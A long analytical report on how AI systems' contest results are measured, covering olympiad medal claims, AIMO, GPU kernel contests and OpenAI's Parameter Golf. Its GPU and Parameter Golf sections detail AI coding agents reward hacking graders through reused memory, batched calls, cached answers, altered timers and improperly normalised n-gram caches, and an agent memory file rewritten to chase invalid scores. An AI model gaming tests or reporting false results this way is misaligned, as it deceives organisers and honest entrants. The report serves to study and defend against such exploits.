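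A year later, OpenAI's system came first in both. The organisers had chosen a heuristic task that they expected to favour people. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, although he stressed that this was hard to estimate. In the algorithm final, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human.

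The order in which the system solved the problems again differed from how hard they were for people. It quickly solved problem C, which no human finalist solved, but needed about three hours for problem D, which at least one person solved. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that in tests on earlier contests the system had usually finished everything in under an hour. He attributed the delay to unusually hard problems, and observers agreed that D and E were exceptionally hard. Some of the earlier problems may also have been in the model's training data, which could have made it look faster in those tests than it was.

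OpenAI also sponsored the 2026 event, which was billed as an exhibition match between humans and AI and offered 600,000 yen to any finalist who beat the AI and came first. OpenAI therefore had an interest in the publicity, but it could have changed the result only by interfering with the problems or the scoring, and nothing suggests that it did. The finalists' reactions are also some evidence that the result was fair. Dębiak, who had every reason to look for an excuse, said that the system had "completely demolished" the human competitors.

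The published conditions of the main results vary a good deal:

| Contest | System | Result | Conditions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI | 35 of 42 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet |
| IMO 2025 | Google | 35 of 42 | 4.5-hour limit, solutions explored in parallel, general tips and sample solutions supplied |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Several models together, nine submissions on the hardest problem |
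| AtCoder heuristic 2025 | OpenAI | Second | Ten hours without human help |
| AtCoder algorithm 2026 | OpenAI | First | No internet, one model with a small harness that adds computing |
| IMO 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 of 42 each | Fixed deadline, no human help |

None of these accounts includes a figure for the computing power used. Google did not say how many solutions its model explored in parallel, and Minaiev did not say how much computing the AtCoder harness added. The table doesn't show what each result cost or whether a customer could buy the same performance.

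### Contests with rules written for AI

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize on Kaggle, whose third round was described earlier, sets most of the conditions that the companies left open. The problems are new, as at the IMO, and every program has the same equipment and time limit. Kaggle runs the programs itself, so nobody can give them hints during the run. XTX Markets, the sponsor, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's hope that the contest will let people compare problem-solving strategies "at a technical level".

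The limits are tight. A program has an average of six minutes for each problem, while an IMO contestant has an average of 90.

No one claimed the $1.5 million prize in the third round, which ended in 2026. *AIMO Remarks* (Frieder, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, reviewed the best entries of the 2025 contest and found that open models were rapidly catching up with commercial ones on tasks that researchers agree are the right ones to measure.

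To keep this control, AIMO does not ask for proofs. The sixth problem of the 2025 IMO would fit AIMO's format because its answer is a whole number. A program that found the number by trying small grids and spotting a pattern would get full credit. Epoch AI notes that independent testers who marked language models on that problem used a scheme that gave 1 point out of 7 for a construction with the right number of tiles. AIMO also requires open models, which excludes many of the strongest systems, so its results can't show what the best AI can do. Its other reported weaknesses are that luck plays a large part in a single run and that the prize structure rewards gambling.

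In 2026, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) opened a separate track to AI companies. IOAI's *Rules & Format* set out the procedures, the ranking system and the publication of results before the event, closing the gap that caused trouble at the IMO. But the track has its own conflict of interest. A sponsor may enter two models free and other organisations one, with a fee of €25,000 for each further model. Every registered organisation may also nominate someone to the track's jury, subject to approval.

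### Ability and medals

The results are good evidence of ability because the problems were new, anyone can read the 2025 proofs, and the system competed in the AtCoder finals in the presence of the people it was beating. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a frequent critic of AI hype, said in an interview reproduced in Kazan Federal University's *Мировые новости математики* that solving problems at the level of the world's top 67 students takes real skill. Later results make it even harder to attribute the 2025 scores to generous marking.

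Calling a result a "gold medal" also implies that the system did what the students did under the same conditions. The companies' results don't support this, because a student can't work on a problem eight times in parallel or decide after the exam whether the attempt counts. Evan Chen congratulated the researchers but thought comparisons with human medals "more distracting than helpful", and advised readers to look at the problems and solutions instead. This is good advice for people who can follow the mathematics, but most buyers and officials can't, so they rely on the medal label.

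A better procedure would not be expensive. One discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive* of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, proposes that the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem should also mark the AI's. A system that makes several attempts would have to choose which one to submit without human help, and its submission could be no longer than a person's. Companies would have to register before the exam and agree to have every score published, as the students do, and the markers would need to be paid.

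## GPU programming contests and entries that fooled the timer

In most programming contests, the grader mainly checks whether a program gives the right answers. In a GPU programming contest, it also has to time the correct entries accurately, because the fastest one wins. Several entries, some written by coding agents, have recorded times that did not reflect how fast they did the task.

### How a contest scores a kernel

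A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with many processors that work in parallel. Large AI models run on GPUs because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, or matrices, and the processors can share that work. AI Engineer's *GPU programming & kernels* defines a kernel as a function that a program launches on the GPU. Two kernels can give the same output at very different speeds, depending on how busy they keep the processors and how much data they move. AI companies run the same kernels over and over, so a faster one saves them money.

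GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, runs free kernel-writing contests. According to GPU MODE's *News and Announcements*, the contests are meant to teach people to write efficient kernels, improve existing ones and collect programs for training generative models. The first round, in April 2025, was a $100,000 competition hosted by the chip maker AMD, and it covered three kernels used to run DeepSeek's language models.

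An entrant submits code, and the harness runs it on a GPU. The grader compares the output with that of a trusted reference program, allowing for small rounding errors, and only entries that pass receive a time. *Auto-research with codex*, an entrant's account of one contest, explains that coding agents can test, time and submit entries through a command-line tool. The agents get feedback for each input size, so they can try many versions without a person's help.

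When a contest has several workloads, GPU MODE combines the times into a geometric mean. For 13 workloads, the score is

G = (t₁ × t₂ × … × t₁₃)^(1/13)

Halving the time on any one workload lowers this score by about 5%, however long that workload takes. The slowest workload therefore can't dominate the ranking, but one false time can greatly lower the score. If every workload takes 100 milliseconds (ms) and an exploit cuts one measured time to 0.001 ms, an ordinary average falls only to 92 ms, while the geometric mean falls to about 41 ms.

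### Sakana's withdrawn speed-ups

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes and improves kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language. The company claimed very large speed-ups over PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. Its leaderboard, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, listed optimised kernels for tasks such as a matrix multiplication followed by a normalisation and several simpler steps. Programmers who examined the kernels soon found faults, and Sakana withdrew some of its claims. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels get past the correctness check.

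The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark built at Stanford University. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the exploits its developers have seen most often, including one that uses leftover memory:

1. The harness runs the reference program, which writes the correct answer into the GPU's memory.
2. The harness releases that memory without erasing it.
3. The entry asks for memory for its own output and receives the same block.
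4. The entry computes nothing, and the grader finds the correct answer in the block.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simple defence in which the harness keeps the reference answer in memory until the comparison is over, so the entry can't receive that block of memory.

Some KernelBench tasks also had answers that didn't depend on the input. For example, softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the average share is always 1/n. A kernel asked for that average can return 1/n without reading the input and always be right. The task designers didn't intend this shortcut, but the algebra is sound, and a good programmer might make the same simplification. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, removed 43 tasks from its own version of the benchmark for this and similar faults. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired the faulty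 tasks it could and replaced the rest.

Other tasks were too short to time well, because starting a kernel took longer than the calculation. The lab enlarged one until it ran for 6.97 ms instead of 0.013 ms.

### Fifteen calls and one calculation

Short tasks caused a different problem in a contest on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. According to the event page, *Blackwell NVFP4 Kernel Hackathon*, only individuals could enter, and the grand prize was a Dell computer. NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions* lists four problems, set one after another. The last, grouped matrix multiplication, ran from 17 January to 13 February 2026.

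Grouped multiplication is useful for language models with a mixture-of-experts design, which send each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks. *nvfp4 group gemm*, by the entrant who came sixth, explains that different sub-networks receive different amounts of text. The GPU must therefore do several multiplications of different sizes, and a grouped kernel does them all in a single launch. It divides the output into tiles of 128 by 128 numbers and gives each tile to one processor, as another entrant describes in *Optimizing an NVFP4 Group GEMM Kernel on Blackwell*.

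In March, GPU MODE (2026) published an account of an AI agent's entry for this problem. The harness timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15, a common way to reduce measurement noise when one call takes only a few microseconds (µs). A legitimate entry took 18.75 µs per call, or about 281 µs for all 15. The agent's entry did the work of all 15 calls in one of them, which took 72.51 µs, and did nothing in the other 14. The harness divided 72.51 by 15 and reported 4.83 µs per call.

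The entry did all the required arithmetic while the timer was running, and its outputs were correct. Someone with 15 of these problems ready at once would have finished them 3.9 times faster. But the contest was meant to measure how long one call takes, and an AI model usually can't prepare 15 calls in advance, because later steps depend on earlier ones. The entry could combine the calls only because all 15 inputs were already available.

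The agent had switched the trick off for the larger cases. The table of test cases from GPU MODE suggests why:

| Case | Groups | Output tiles | Idle processors, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | about 148 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | about 148 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 120 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 128 | 20 |

In the first two cases, a single call already gives every processor a tile, so combining calls can't put idle processors to work. These calls also take longer, so the fixed startup time matters less. In the small cases, combining calls both fills idle processors and reduces total startup time. Filling the idle processors can improve speed by at most 23%, since 148 is 23% more than 120. Most of the 3.9-fold gain therefore presumably came from starting once instead of 15 times.

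Using the trick on only half the cases would still have greatly affected the ranking. If both small cases ran 3.9 times faster and the large ones were unchanged, the geometric mean of the four times would fall by almost half. The large cases would also have shown ordinary times, making the entry look less suspicious.

An organiser can prevent this by withholding each input until the previous call has finished and the grader has checked its output. The harness then has to wait for the GPU after every call and exclude that wait from the result, which is difficult when the call takes less than 20 µs.

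### A cached answer in first place

The eigenvalue contest of July 2026 was flawed because it reused inputs. Entrants received batches of symmetric matrices and had to find their eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or reverses without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps (1, 1) to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.

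An entry by the user msuiche took first place with a score of 1.203 ms, against 7.100 ms for second place. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes how it did so. Twinkle, msuiche's AI agent, wrote both the entry and the post.

The agent first spent days on honest solvers. These used NVIDIA's standard routine for most matrices but detected several special kinds and handled those faster. In one workload, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to −1 or +1, so the solver could read the eigenvectors almost directly from the matrix. This cut the time for that workload from more than 100 ms to about 8.4 ms and lowered the overall score by about 17%. The shortcut was partly a real improvement, since it worked for any matrix of that kind, but it was also partly fitted to the test, which gave the agent its only reason to write it.

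The best honest version scored 29.9 ms, which would have placed it just outside the top twenty. The agent then looked more closely at the harness. Before timing an entry, the harness ran it on copies of all the inputs and checked its answers, then started the timer and gave the same inputs to the same running program.

The winning entry solved each batch during this untimed round and saved the answer. It identified each batch by its dimensions and 256 numbers spread evenly through it. In the timed round, it found the same 256 numbers and returned the saved answer. Most of the 1.203 ms went to reading those numbers and looking up the answer.

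The entry passed every correctness check because its saved answers were correct. The grader multiplied each matrix by its eigenvectors to confirm that the matrix only stretched them, rebuilt the matrix from the answer, and confirmed that the eigenvectors were perpendicular and of length 1. None of these checks could detect when the entry had calculated the answer. Before each timed run, the harness cleared one of the GPU's caches, a small store of recently used data, but the entry kept its answers elsewhere.

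The entry also had a bug that the contest never exposed. The largest batches contained about 168 million numbers, so the entry checked only one in every 655,360. If a number between those positions changed, the entry would return the answer to the old problem.

Twinkle proposes never showing an entry a timed input beforehand and never reusing one. Even a secret input should be used only once, because an entry can save its answer the first time it sees the input and return it on later calls. If the harness timed 50 calls with the same secret batch, the first might take 30 ms and the other 49 might take 1.2 ms each, for an average of less than 1.8 ms.

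Fresh inputs alone would not have stopped the grouped-multiplication entry, because an entry can combine 15 different problems if it can access them all at once. The harness needs to supply new inputs one at a time.

A service that often receives the same matrix should save the answer, and Twinkle suggests that a contest could publish separate times for new and repeated inputs. But the other serious entries presumably solved the problem on every timed call, so ranking the saved answer against them made no sense.

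The technical part of the account is convincing. It includes an outline of the code, and its 13 honest workload times do give a geometric mean of about 30 ms. Twinkle's claim that it and the entrant treated the score as an exploit and did not claim a breakthrough is harder to check, and they had submitted the entry to a public ranking, where it came first. The post doesn't say who removed the entry. It describes the entry as "about seven times faster than second place", but its own figures make it 5.9 times faster.

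Twinkle also suggests running the correctness check and the timing in separate processes, so that an entry can't carry saved answers from one to the other. Separation would help with a wider problem that josusanmartin (2026) reported in March in *GPU MODE Home Challenge Evaluator Audit*. The user submitted deliberately invalid entries to 11 GPU MODE leaderboards, and the grader accepted them on all 11. The entries ran in the same process as the grader and could interfere with it. On one leaderboard, the invalid entry took 11.5 µs, while the next-best entry took almost 40 ms.

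Newer benchmarks try to prevent this from the start. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer and accuracy checks in processes that the entry can't reach. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes protection against reward hacking in its specification instead of relying on reviewing the leaderboard afterwards.

### What hardware limits can rule out

Some false times are easy to recognise because no chip could achieve them. josusanmartin found a one-nanosecond time that had stood on a matrix multiplication leaderboard since November 2025. One of the contest's test cases needs about 172 billion arithmetic operations. Finishing it in a nanosecond would require about 170,000 times the peak speed of an H100.

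A kernel can't run faster than the chip can do the arithmetic or move the data. The minimum time, often called the speed of light, is therefore

T_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an H100 needs to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the H100 can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 ms. If an entry reports less than 0.138 ms, either it did not do the work as specified or the timer is wrong.

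Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a whole benchmark around such limits. The team, from NVIDIA, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and used software to estimate the minimum time for each. If T_k is the entry's time and T_b is that of a good existing kernel, the entry's score is

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

Suppose the minimum is 50 µs and the existing kernel takes 100 µs. An entry that also takes 100 µs scores 0.5, one that takes 75 µs scores 0.67, and one that reaches the minimum scores 1. An incorrect entry scores 0.

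Most earlier benchmarks reported an entry's speed-up over PyTorch, which also depends on how slow PyTorch is on that problem. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between this speed-up and how close a kernel came to the hardware limit. Some kernels were 10 times faster than PyTorch but still took more than 10 times the minimum time the hardware allows. The new score also limits what a false time can gain, because a time below that minimum alerts the organisers, while a reported speed-up has no upper limit.

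However, the limit catches only the most extreme cases. The grouped-multiplication entry did all its arithmetic, so its time could not have broken a physical limit. The eigenvalue entry would probably have passed a limit based on moving data. Reading the largest batch and writing its eigenvectors takes about 0.17 ms on a B200, the chip used in the contest, and the entry's score was 1.2 ms. A limit based on arithmetic might have caught it, but the amount of arithmetic depends on the method and the matrices.

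The special matrices in that contest also show how a limit can be too strict. Lin and colleagues calculate their minimum time from the size of the inputs and ignore the values, so a legitimate kernel that exploits repeated or structured values might beat it. They treat such a result as a reason to inspect both the entry and the limit.

### Reward hacking by NVIDIA's own agents

To produce the existing kernels for comparison, Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimise all 235 problems. Their checks rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. The most common kinds were these:

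| Exploit | Submissions | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Calculates with shorter, less exact numbers and converts the result |
| Altered timer | 134 | Replaces a function that the harness uses to measure time |
| Hidden work | 100 | Puts the calculation in a separate queue that the timer doesn't follow |
| Saved output | 67 | Returns an answer saved during the correctness check |

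Lower precision made up 44% of the rejections, but it isn't always cheating. Programmers often use numbers with fewer bits when a task doesn't need full accuracy, and Lin and colleagues allow this under certain conditions. The 14.5% therefore depends partly on those conditions.

Their harness copies each input to a new memory address before every timed run, so an entry can't recognise it by its address. The eigenvalue entry would have got around this because it checked the input's values. To catch that kind of caching, the team relies on a language model that reads the code. People also review any kernel before it becomes the new baseline.

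Human review is important because one undetected exploit could lower everyone else's score. In the earlier example, if a hacked kernel with a false time of 51 µs became the standard, the score of an honest entry that took 75 µs would drop from 0.67 to 0.04.

The defences also restrict honest entrants. The harness bans extra work queues, called streams, which ordinary programs use to do several things at once, because agents use them to hide work. Its memory management can also disadvantage some kernels written without PyTorch. Lin and colleagues accept both restrictions for the sake of a safer test.

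*CompoundingKernel* (2026) compares kernel-writing systems that use different safeguards, including automatic checks, rules enforced by a person, and zero reward for using PyTorch. Two systems' scores may therefore differ partly because one system's checks rejected solutions that the other's would have accepted.

### KernelGuard

GPU MODE's contests face the same exploits from public entrants. The evaluation code in KernelBot, the software that runs the contests, is public, so entrants and their agents can study it for flaws. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a defence called KernelGuard in a paper at ICML 2026, *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*.

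KernelGuard has three layers. The first uses fixed rules, initially written by experts, to look for known tricks in an entry's code. The second looks for physically impossible times, with enough margin to avoid rejecting honest entries. In the third, a language model with access to tools examines entries for new tricks. High-confidence findings become new fixed rules, which people can inspect and which cost much less to run than the model.

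Baslak and colleagues tested KernelGuard on three AMD contests over 32 days. Before they switched it on, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions, or 3.45%, were hacks. Afterwards the figure was 152 of 40,998, or 0.37%.

This drop is far too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. Entrants may have stopped cheating because they expected to get caught. A few agents that had submitted thousands of hacked entries may have finished or moved to another contest. Or entrants may have found tricks that KernelGuard could not detect.

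A count of detected hacks can't distinguish between the first and last of these. If h is the true share of hacked entries, r is the share of hacks that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest entries that it wrongly flags, the detected share is

D = r × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose 4% of entries were hacks in both periods and the detector made no false accusations. If it caught 86% of the hacks in the first period but only 9% in the second, the detected share would fall from about 3.4% to 0.4%. Such a large decline in detection would be extreme, but a smaller one could explain part of the observed drop. Agents can adapt quickly if they learn from every rejection which trick to avoid, much as Kaggle entrants can learn from repeated scores.

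False positives also matter when hacks are rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest entries in the second period, about 41 of the 152 flagged entries would be honest.

Organisers could also test KernelGuard by submitting known hacks under ordinary accounts and counting how many it catches. They could have experts examine a random sample of the entries it accepts. If the experts could recognise the hacks and found none in a sample of 1,000, the organisers could be about 95% sure that hacks made up less than 0.3% of accepted entries. Switching KernelGuard on for a random half of the entrants would separate its effect from changes over time, but the organisers would still need a way to find hacks that it missed.

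Despite these doubts, the figures show that hacking was common before KernelGuard, unless most of the 4,889 cases were false alarms. They are also consistent with the guard working well, since fixed rules should stop agents from repeating or copying a known trick, but they do not show that only 0.37% of later entries were hacked.

### Honest entries that detectors flag

METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge used Claude to look for cheating, and one entrant says Claude rejected a legitimate kernel. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes the task as adding up a list of numbers while skipping some according to a rule. The entrant, who was also working with Claude, changed a standard setting that can reduce how long a kernel waits for memory.

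The kernel passed the correctness tests, and Claude reviewed it as legitimate, with no evidence of reward hacking. The system still flagged it for reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard. The supposed hack had not made the kernel faster. It handled about 423,000 numbers a second, compared with about 430,000 for the entrant's starting version.

This is one entrant's account, and METR might describe the case differently. If the account is accurate, the fault was probably in how the system combined the model's review with its other checks, since the review had cleared the entry. The entrant filed a bug report and published the code so that others could repeat the test.

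When cheating is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest entries than hacks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest entries. If 3.45% of 10,000 entries are hacked, it flags about 328 hacks and 97 honest entries, so 23% of its flags are wrong. If only 0.37% are hacked, the same detector flags about 35 hacks and 100 honest entries, so 74% are wrong.

Timing errors can also occur when nobody is trying to cheat. Arellano, writing for the company Wafer, describes one that appeared when the operating system moved a program from one part of the computer's main processor to another. Keeping the program in one place removed the error, which could have changed the ranking.

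Organisers can reduce false accusations by retesting flagged entries before judging them. They could run each one in a new process and time it on new inputs, supplied one at a time. In the example with rare hacks, they would need to rerun only 135 of 10,000 entries. The eigenvalue entry would have taken longer than 1.203 ms in such a test, while the kernel in METR's challenge should have run at about the same speed as before.

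## OpenAI's Parameter Golf and copied invalid entries

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest ran from 18 March to 1 May 2026, and entrants could read one another's entries while it was open. The task was to train the best language model that could fit, together with its training code, into 16 megabytes (MB). Training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks, although the entry period lasted little more than six. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents. Entries were submitted on the code-sharing site GitHub as pull requests, which are public proposals to add something to a project. Anyone could see an entry's code and claimed score before the organisers had checked either. OpenAI says it reproduced every result on the official leaderboard.

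### Bits per byte

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The contest measured how much probability a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a fixed set of web pages. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the text is B bytes long, the score in bits per byte is

BPB = (−log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − …) / B

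A lower score is better. Suppose the text is "blue sky", which takes 8 bytes. A model that splits it into the tokens "blue" and " sky" and gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 uses 2 bits for the first and 4 for the second, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. A model that treats "blue sky" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/64 also uses 6 bits and scores the same. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison of scores between models with different vocabularies.

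The score also measures compression. Two people with the same model could send each other the text in about that many bits, provided the receiver can calculate each token's probability before seeing the token. Most of the contest's disputes were about entries that failed this condition.

OpenAI's baseline, a nine-layer model with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, scored 1.2244.

### A better model or a better way of taking the test

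The rules gave entrants another ten minutes of computing time for evaluation. Mintlify's *record submissions*, a guide to the rules, encouraged them to push evaluation methods as aggressively as training methods.

One early gain needed no change to the model. The baseline cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the first tokens in a block had almost no context. Entrants moved the window forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token about 960 tokens of context. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) puts the improvement at 0.032 bits per byte, about a fifth of the contest's total accepted improvement, for 16 times as much computation. The change seems fair, since anyone using the model would also give it the available context, but it only corrected a weak measurement.

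Test-time training, which had helped to win the ARC contests, was harder to judge. An accepted entry by samacqua scored a passage, trained a small set of added weights on it, and then scored the next passage with the updated model. It reset those weights at the end of each document. A receiver could make the same updates, because it would already have decoded the passage by then. OpenAI called the method valid but said such entries needed careful review.

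Training on a passage before scoring it makes the method invalid. In *Record*, minh-stakc (2026) trained the model on each document in five rounds, rescored all its passages in every round, and counted only the scores from the last round. By then the model had already trained on the text it was predicting. Its score fell from 1.1264 to 0.8186. The organiser valerio-oai closed the entry as "equivalent to training on test".

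### Caches of word sequences

An entry can also learn during the test by counting, which takes less compute. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram cache records which token followed each short sequence in the text scored so far. If a page has used an unusual name three times, the cache can help predict the second half of the name when the first half appears again. The entry mixes the cache's probability for the next token with the model's.

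In *Record*, Asukabot0 (2026) claimed 0.9581 with such a cache. Another participant, MatoTeziTanka, confirmed in a review posted under the entry that it scored each passage before training on it or updating the counts. But the entry read the counts incorrectly. It used the preceding tokens and the correct next token to pick a slot in a fixed table, and it added together the counts of unrelated sequences that landed in the same slot. It looked up only the correct token and never calculated what the cache would have given the others.

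According to that review, valerio-oai ruled on 27 March that caches may not use the correct token to find the slot. The review also cites a condition that a probability may depend only on the submitted files and the earlier text. Looking up a token's own count is acceptable in itself, since any model has to give the correct token some probability, but looking up that token alone causes the harm. The remedy valerio-oai suggested, reweighting the whole vocabulary, supports this reading because it would make the probabilities of all the tokens sum to 1.

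To see how the fault lowers a score, suppose a model gives each of the 1,024 tokens a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits per token. The cache's table is so crowded that it returns 0.5 for whatever token the entry looks up. Averaging the two gives the correct token a probability of about 0.25, for a loss of only 2 bits. But every other token would also have received about 0.25, so the probabilities would sum to more than 256 instead of 1. Dividing by that sum would return the correct token to 1/1,024 and the loss to 10 bits. At the baseline's average of 2.4 bytes per token, the fault lowers the reported score from about 4.2 to 0.8 bits per byte without improving the predictions.

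If the probabilities at a position sum to Z instead of 1, the entry's measured loss there is log₂ Z bits too low. With the baseline's tokenizer, a sum of 1.32 at every position would lower the score by 0.17 bits per byte, as much as all the accepted gains in the contest combined.

abaybektursun, whose cache entry claimed 0.3779, reported that smaller tables with more collisions could improve the score. For a genuine predictor, mixing up unrelated counts should do harm. Another entrant rebuilt a cache so that it looked up all 1,024 tokens and made their probabilities sum to 1. The score got worse by 0.12 bits per byte, and the entrant attributed that part of the original gain to inflated probabilities.

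Some claimed scores were obviously impossible. OpenAI's *Pull requests*, a list of open entries on 27 March, includes claims of 0.0881, 0.0274 and 0.00000035 bits per byte. The validation text has about 48 million tokens, or very roughly 177 million bytes. At the lowest of those scores, all of it would compress to about eight bytes. That entry's title mentions a "full-rescore" n-gram method, which suggests that the cache already contained the text it was predicting.

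### How the invalid methods spread

OpenAI reports that when entries outside the guidelines got unusually strong scores, other agents sometimes copied their ideas and "continued down the same invalid path". The public record contains several examples.

travispchen, in *Record*, started from the entry that later led to the ruling and changed how far it trusted the cache for sequences of different lengths. The score fell from about 0.67 to 0.5466. The comparison was careful, but it measured an improvement in a faulty quantity. The ruling came the day after travispchen submitted.

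MatoTeziTanka had flagged the same flaw in eight other entries by the time of the Asukabot0 review. The list of 27 March also includes an entry from a different account with the same title and average score (0.9581) as Asukabot0's. A third participant's change log, co-signed by Anthropic's Claude, describes that score as "proven" and the code as ready to run.

The change log on the page of *Record*, another cache entry, describes an agent's memory file that originally contained the right instruction, to stick to 1.1194, the accepted record at the time. An update co-signed by Claude deleted that instruction and made 0.4416 the new target. The update left out a claim of 0.2952 because it was awaiting a legality review. The log doesn't show whether a person or an agent made the decision.

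This is a predictable result of publishing claims before checking them. An agent told to beat the best score will target the lowest number it can find, and honest entries near 1.12 looked far behind. The delay also hurt people who had copied in good faith. Maio reports in *Return to the Competition* that he had reached 0.9642 with a cache and submitted the result before the ruling. He called the ban retroactive and titled that part of his account "The Rug Pull".

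### Automated triage and the participants' own checks

At times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many for its staff to read. It built a triage bot on Codex, its coding agent, to monitor new entries and flag them for people to review, much as KernelGuard did for GPU contests. OpenAI gives no error rates for the bot.

Participants also helped one another stay within the rules. One entrant and a coding agent ran a bulletin that explained the leading methods. MatoTeziTanka posted reviews drafted with Claude Code, along with quick tests of whether an entry loaded, ran and met the size limit. Asukabot0's entry passed all of these tests despite reporting improper probabilities, which the tests did not check for.

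The reviews seem to have been inconsistent. MatoTeziTanka reviewed the 0.6671 entry on the *Record* page and said it "looks clean", citing the order of scoring and training. Its cache has the same name, BackoffNgramMixer, as the cache in the 0.6683 entry that led to the ruling. The code may differ, but with the same name and such a close score, the reviewer should have checked the cache too.

Two mechanical tests would have caught most of these faults. To expose the faulty caches, the organisers could check that an entry's probabilities for all tokens sum to 1 at a few random positions. To expose entries that have already trained on the text, they could alter the text from some position onwards and check that the probabilities at that position stay the same.

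Codex also helped with the final audit. In *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*, cocohearts (2026) describes using several Codex graders in parallel on 192 late pull requests. A participant, leon2k2k2k, then pointed out that the training data for one entry on the proposed leaderboard included 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents. The audit had already excluded another entry for the same overlap but missed this one, and cocohearts removed it after the comment.

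### Where the accepted gains came from

The final accepted record was 1.05651, by codemath3000, which is 13.7% below the baseline. Paudel and Sheshappanavar divide the progress up to 30 April into three phases:

| Period | Accepted record | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.224 to 1.12 | More context during scoring, weights stored in 6 bits instead of 8, and a larger model in the space saved |
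| 23 March–22 April | 1.12 to 1.064 | A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, layers used more than once, better file compression |
| 23–30 April | 1.064 to 1.058 | Refined test-time training, correction of rounding errors, n-gram methods |

Few individual techniques improved the score by more than 1%, but their combined effect is visible in the text the models write. In a sample leon2k2k2k published in *Parameter Golf*, the baseline continues a passage about a dead man's car insurance with invented words and a long run of the letter y. A model that scored 1.06 continues it with a nearly sensible sentence about creditors.

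Paudel and Sheshappanavar also compared entries with and without each technique. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, n-gram backoff, which falls back on shorter sequences when a long one has no match, had by far the largest advantage, at 0.080. That finding is doubtful because part of the advantage may come from the disallowed caches. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks, but this cut-off would keep entries such as Asukabot0's, at 0.9581. Some n-gram methods were valid, including one in the winning entry's code, but their real benefit was probably much smaller.

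### Who won?

The winning entry's training program was byte-for-byte identical to that of the entry removed for training on validation documents. codemath3000 prepared clean data and changed one setting, the amount of text used to guide the rounding of the weights. The winner's score was only 0.0002 lower than the 1.05670 the removed entry had claimed. This small difference suggests that the leaked documents helped very little, probably because a small model can't memorise much in ten minutes.

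codemath3000 had filed six variants shortly before the deadline, without results, and ran them afterwards. The organisers allowed this under a grace policy for code that was public in time. Another participant, andrewbaggio1, objected that codemath3000 had closed five of the six and kept the one that did well. If that was acceptable, anyone could file many blank entries at the deadline and claim the luckiest. codemath3000 replied that the variants tested two known settings on two known programs, and that the program they built on had appeared only 37 minutes before the deadline, which left no time to test them one by one.

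The reply makes a deliberate search for lucky results unlikely, but picking the best-scoring variant still favors lucky ones. Asukabot0's runs had a standard deviation of 0.0005, so an average of three has a standard error of about 0.0003. The best-scoring of six equally good variants would therefore look about 0.0004 better than it is, which is twice the winner's lead over the program it copied.

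To guard against this, the contest required new records to show an improvement at p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. But cocohearts, in *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, later proposed adding a chain of records at p < 0.25. At that threshold, ten entries no better than the current record would have a 94% chance of producing at least one false record.

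The score of 1.0565 is good evidence of what about a thousand people and their agents could build together in six weeks, but very little evidence of codemath3000's skill compared with that of the people whose work the entry contained. The leaderboard gave each record to one entry, in order of filing, and relied on entrants to credit earlier work themselves. OpenAI partly corrected for this by highlighting nine entries for their ideas, including one by aquariouseworkman that introduced two components many later entries adopted. CodeSOTA, an outside site, has begun to reconstruct which accepted entries built on which. If the organisers reran each entry alongside the one it built on, the leaderboard could also show how much each entrant had added.

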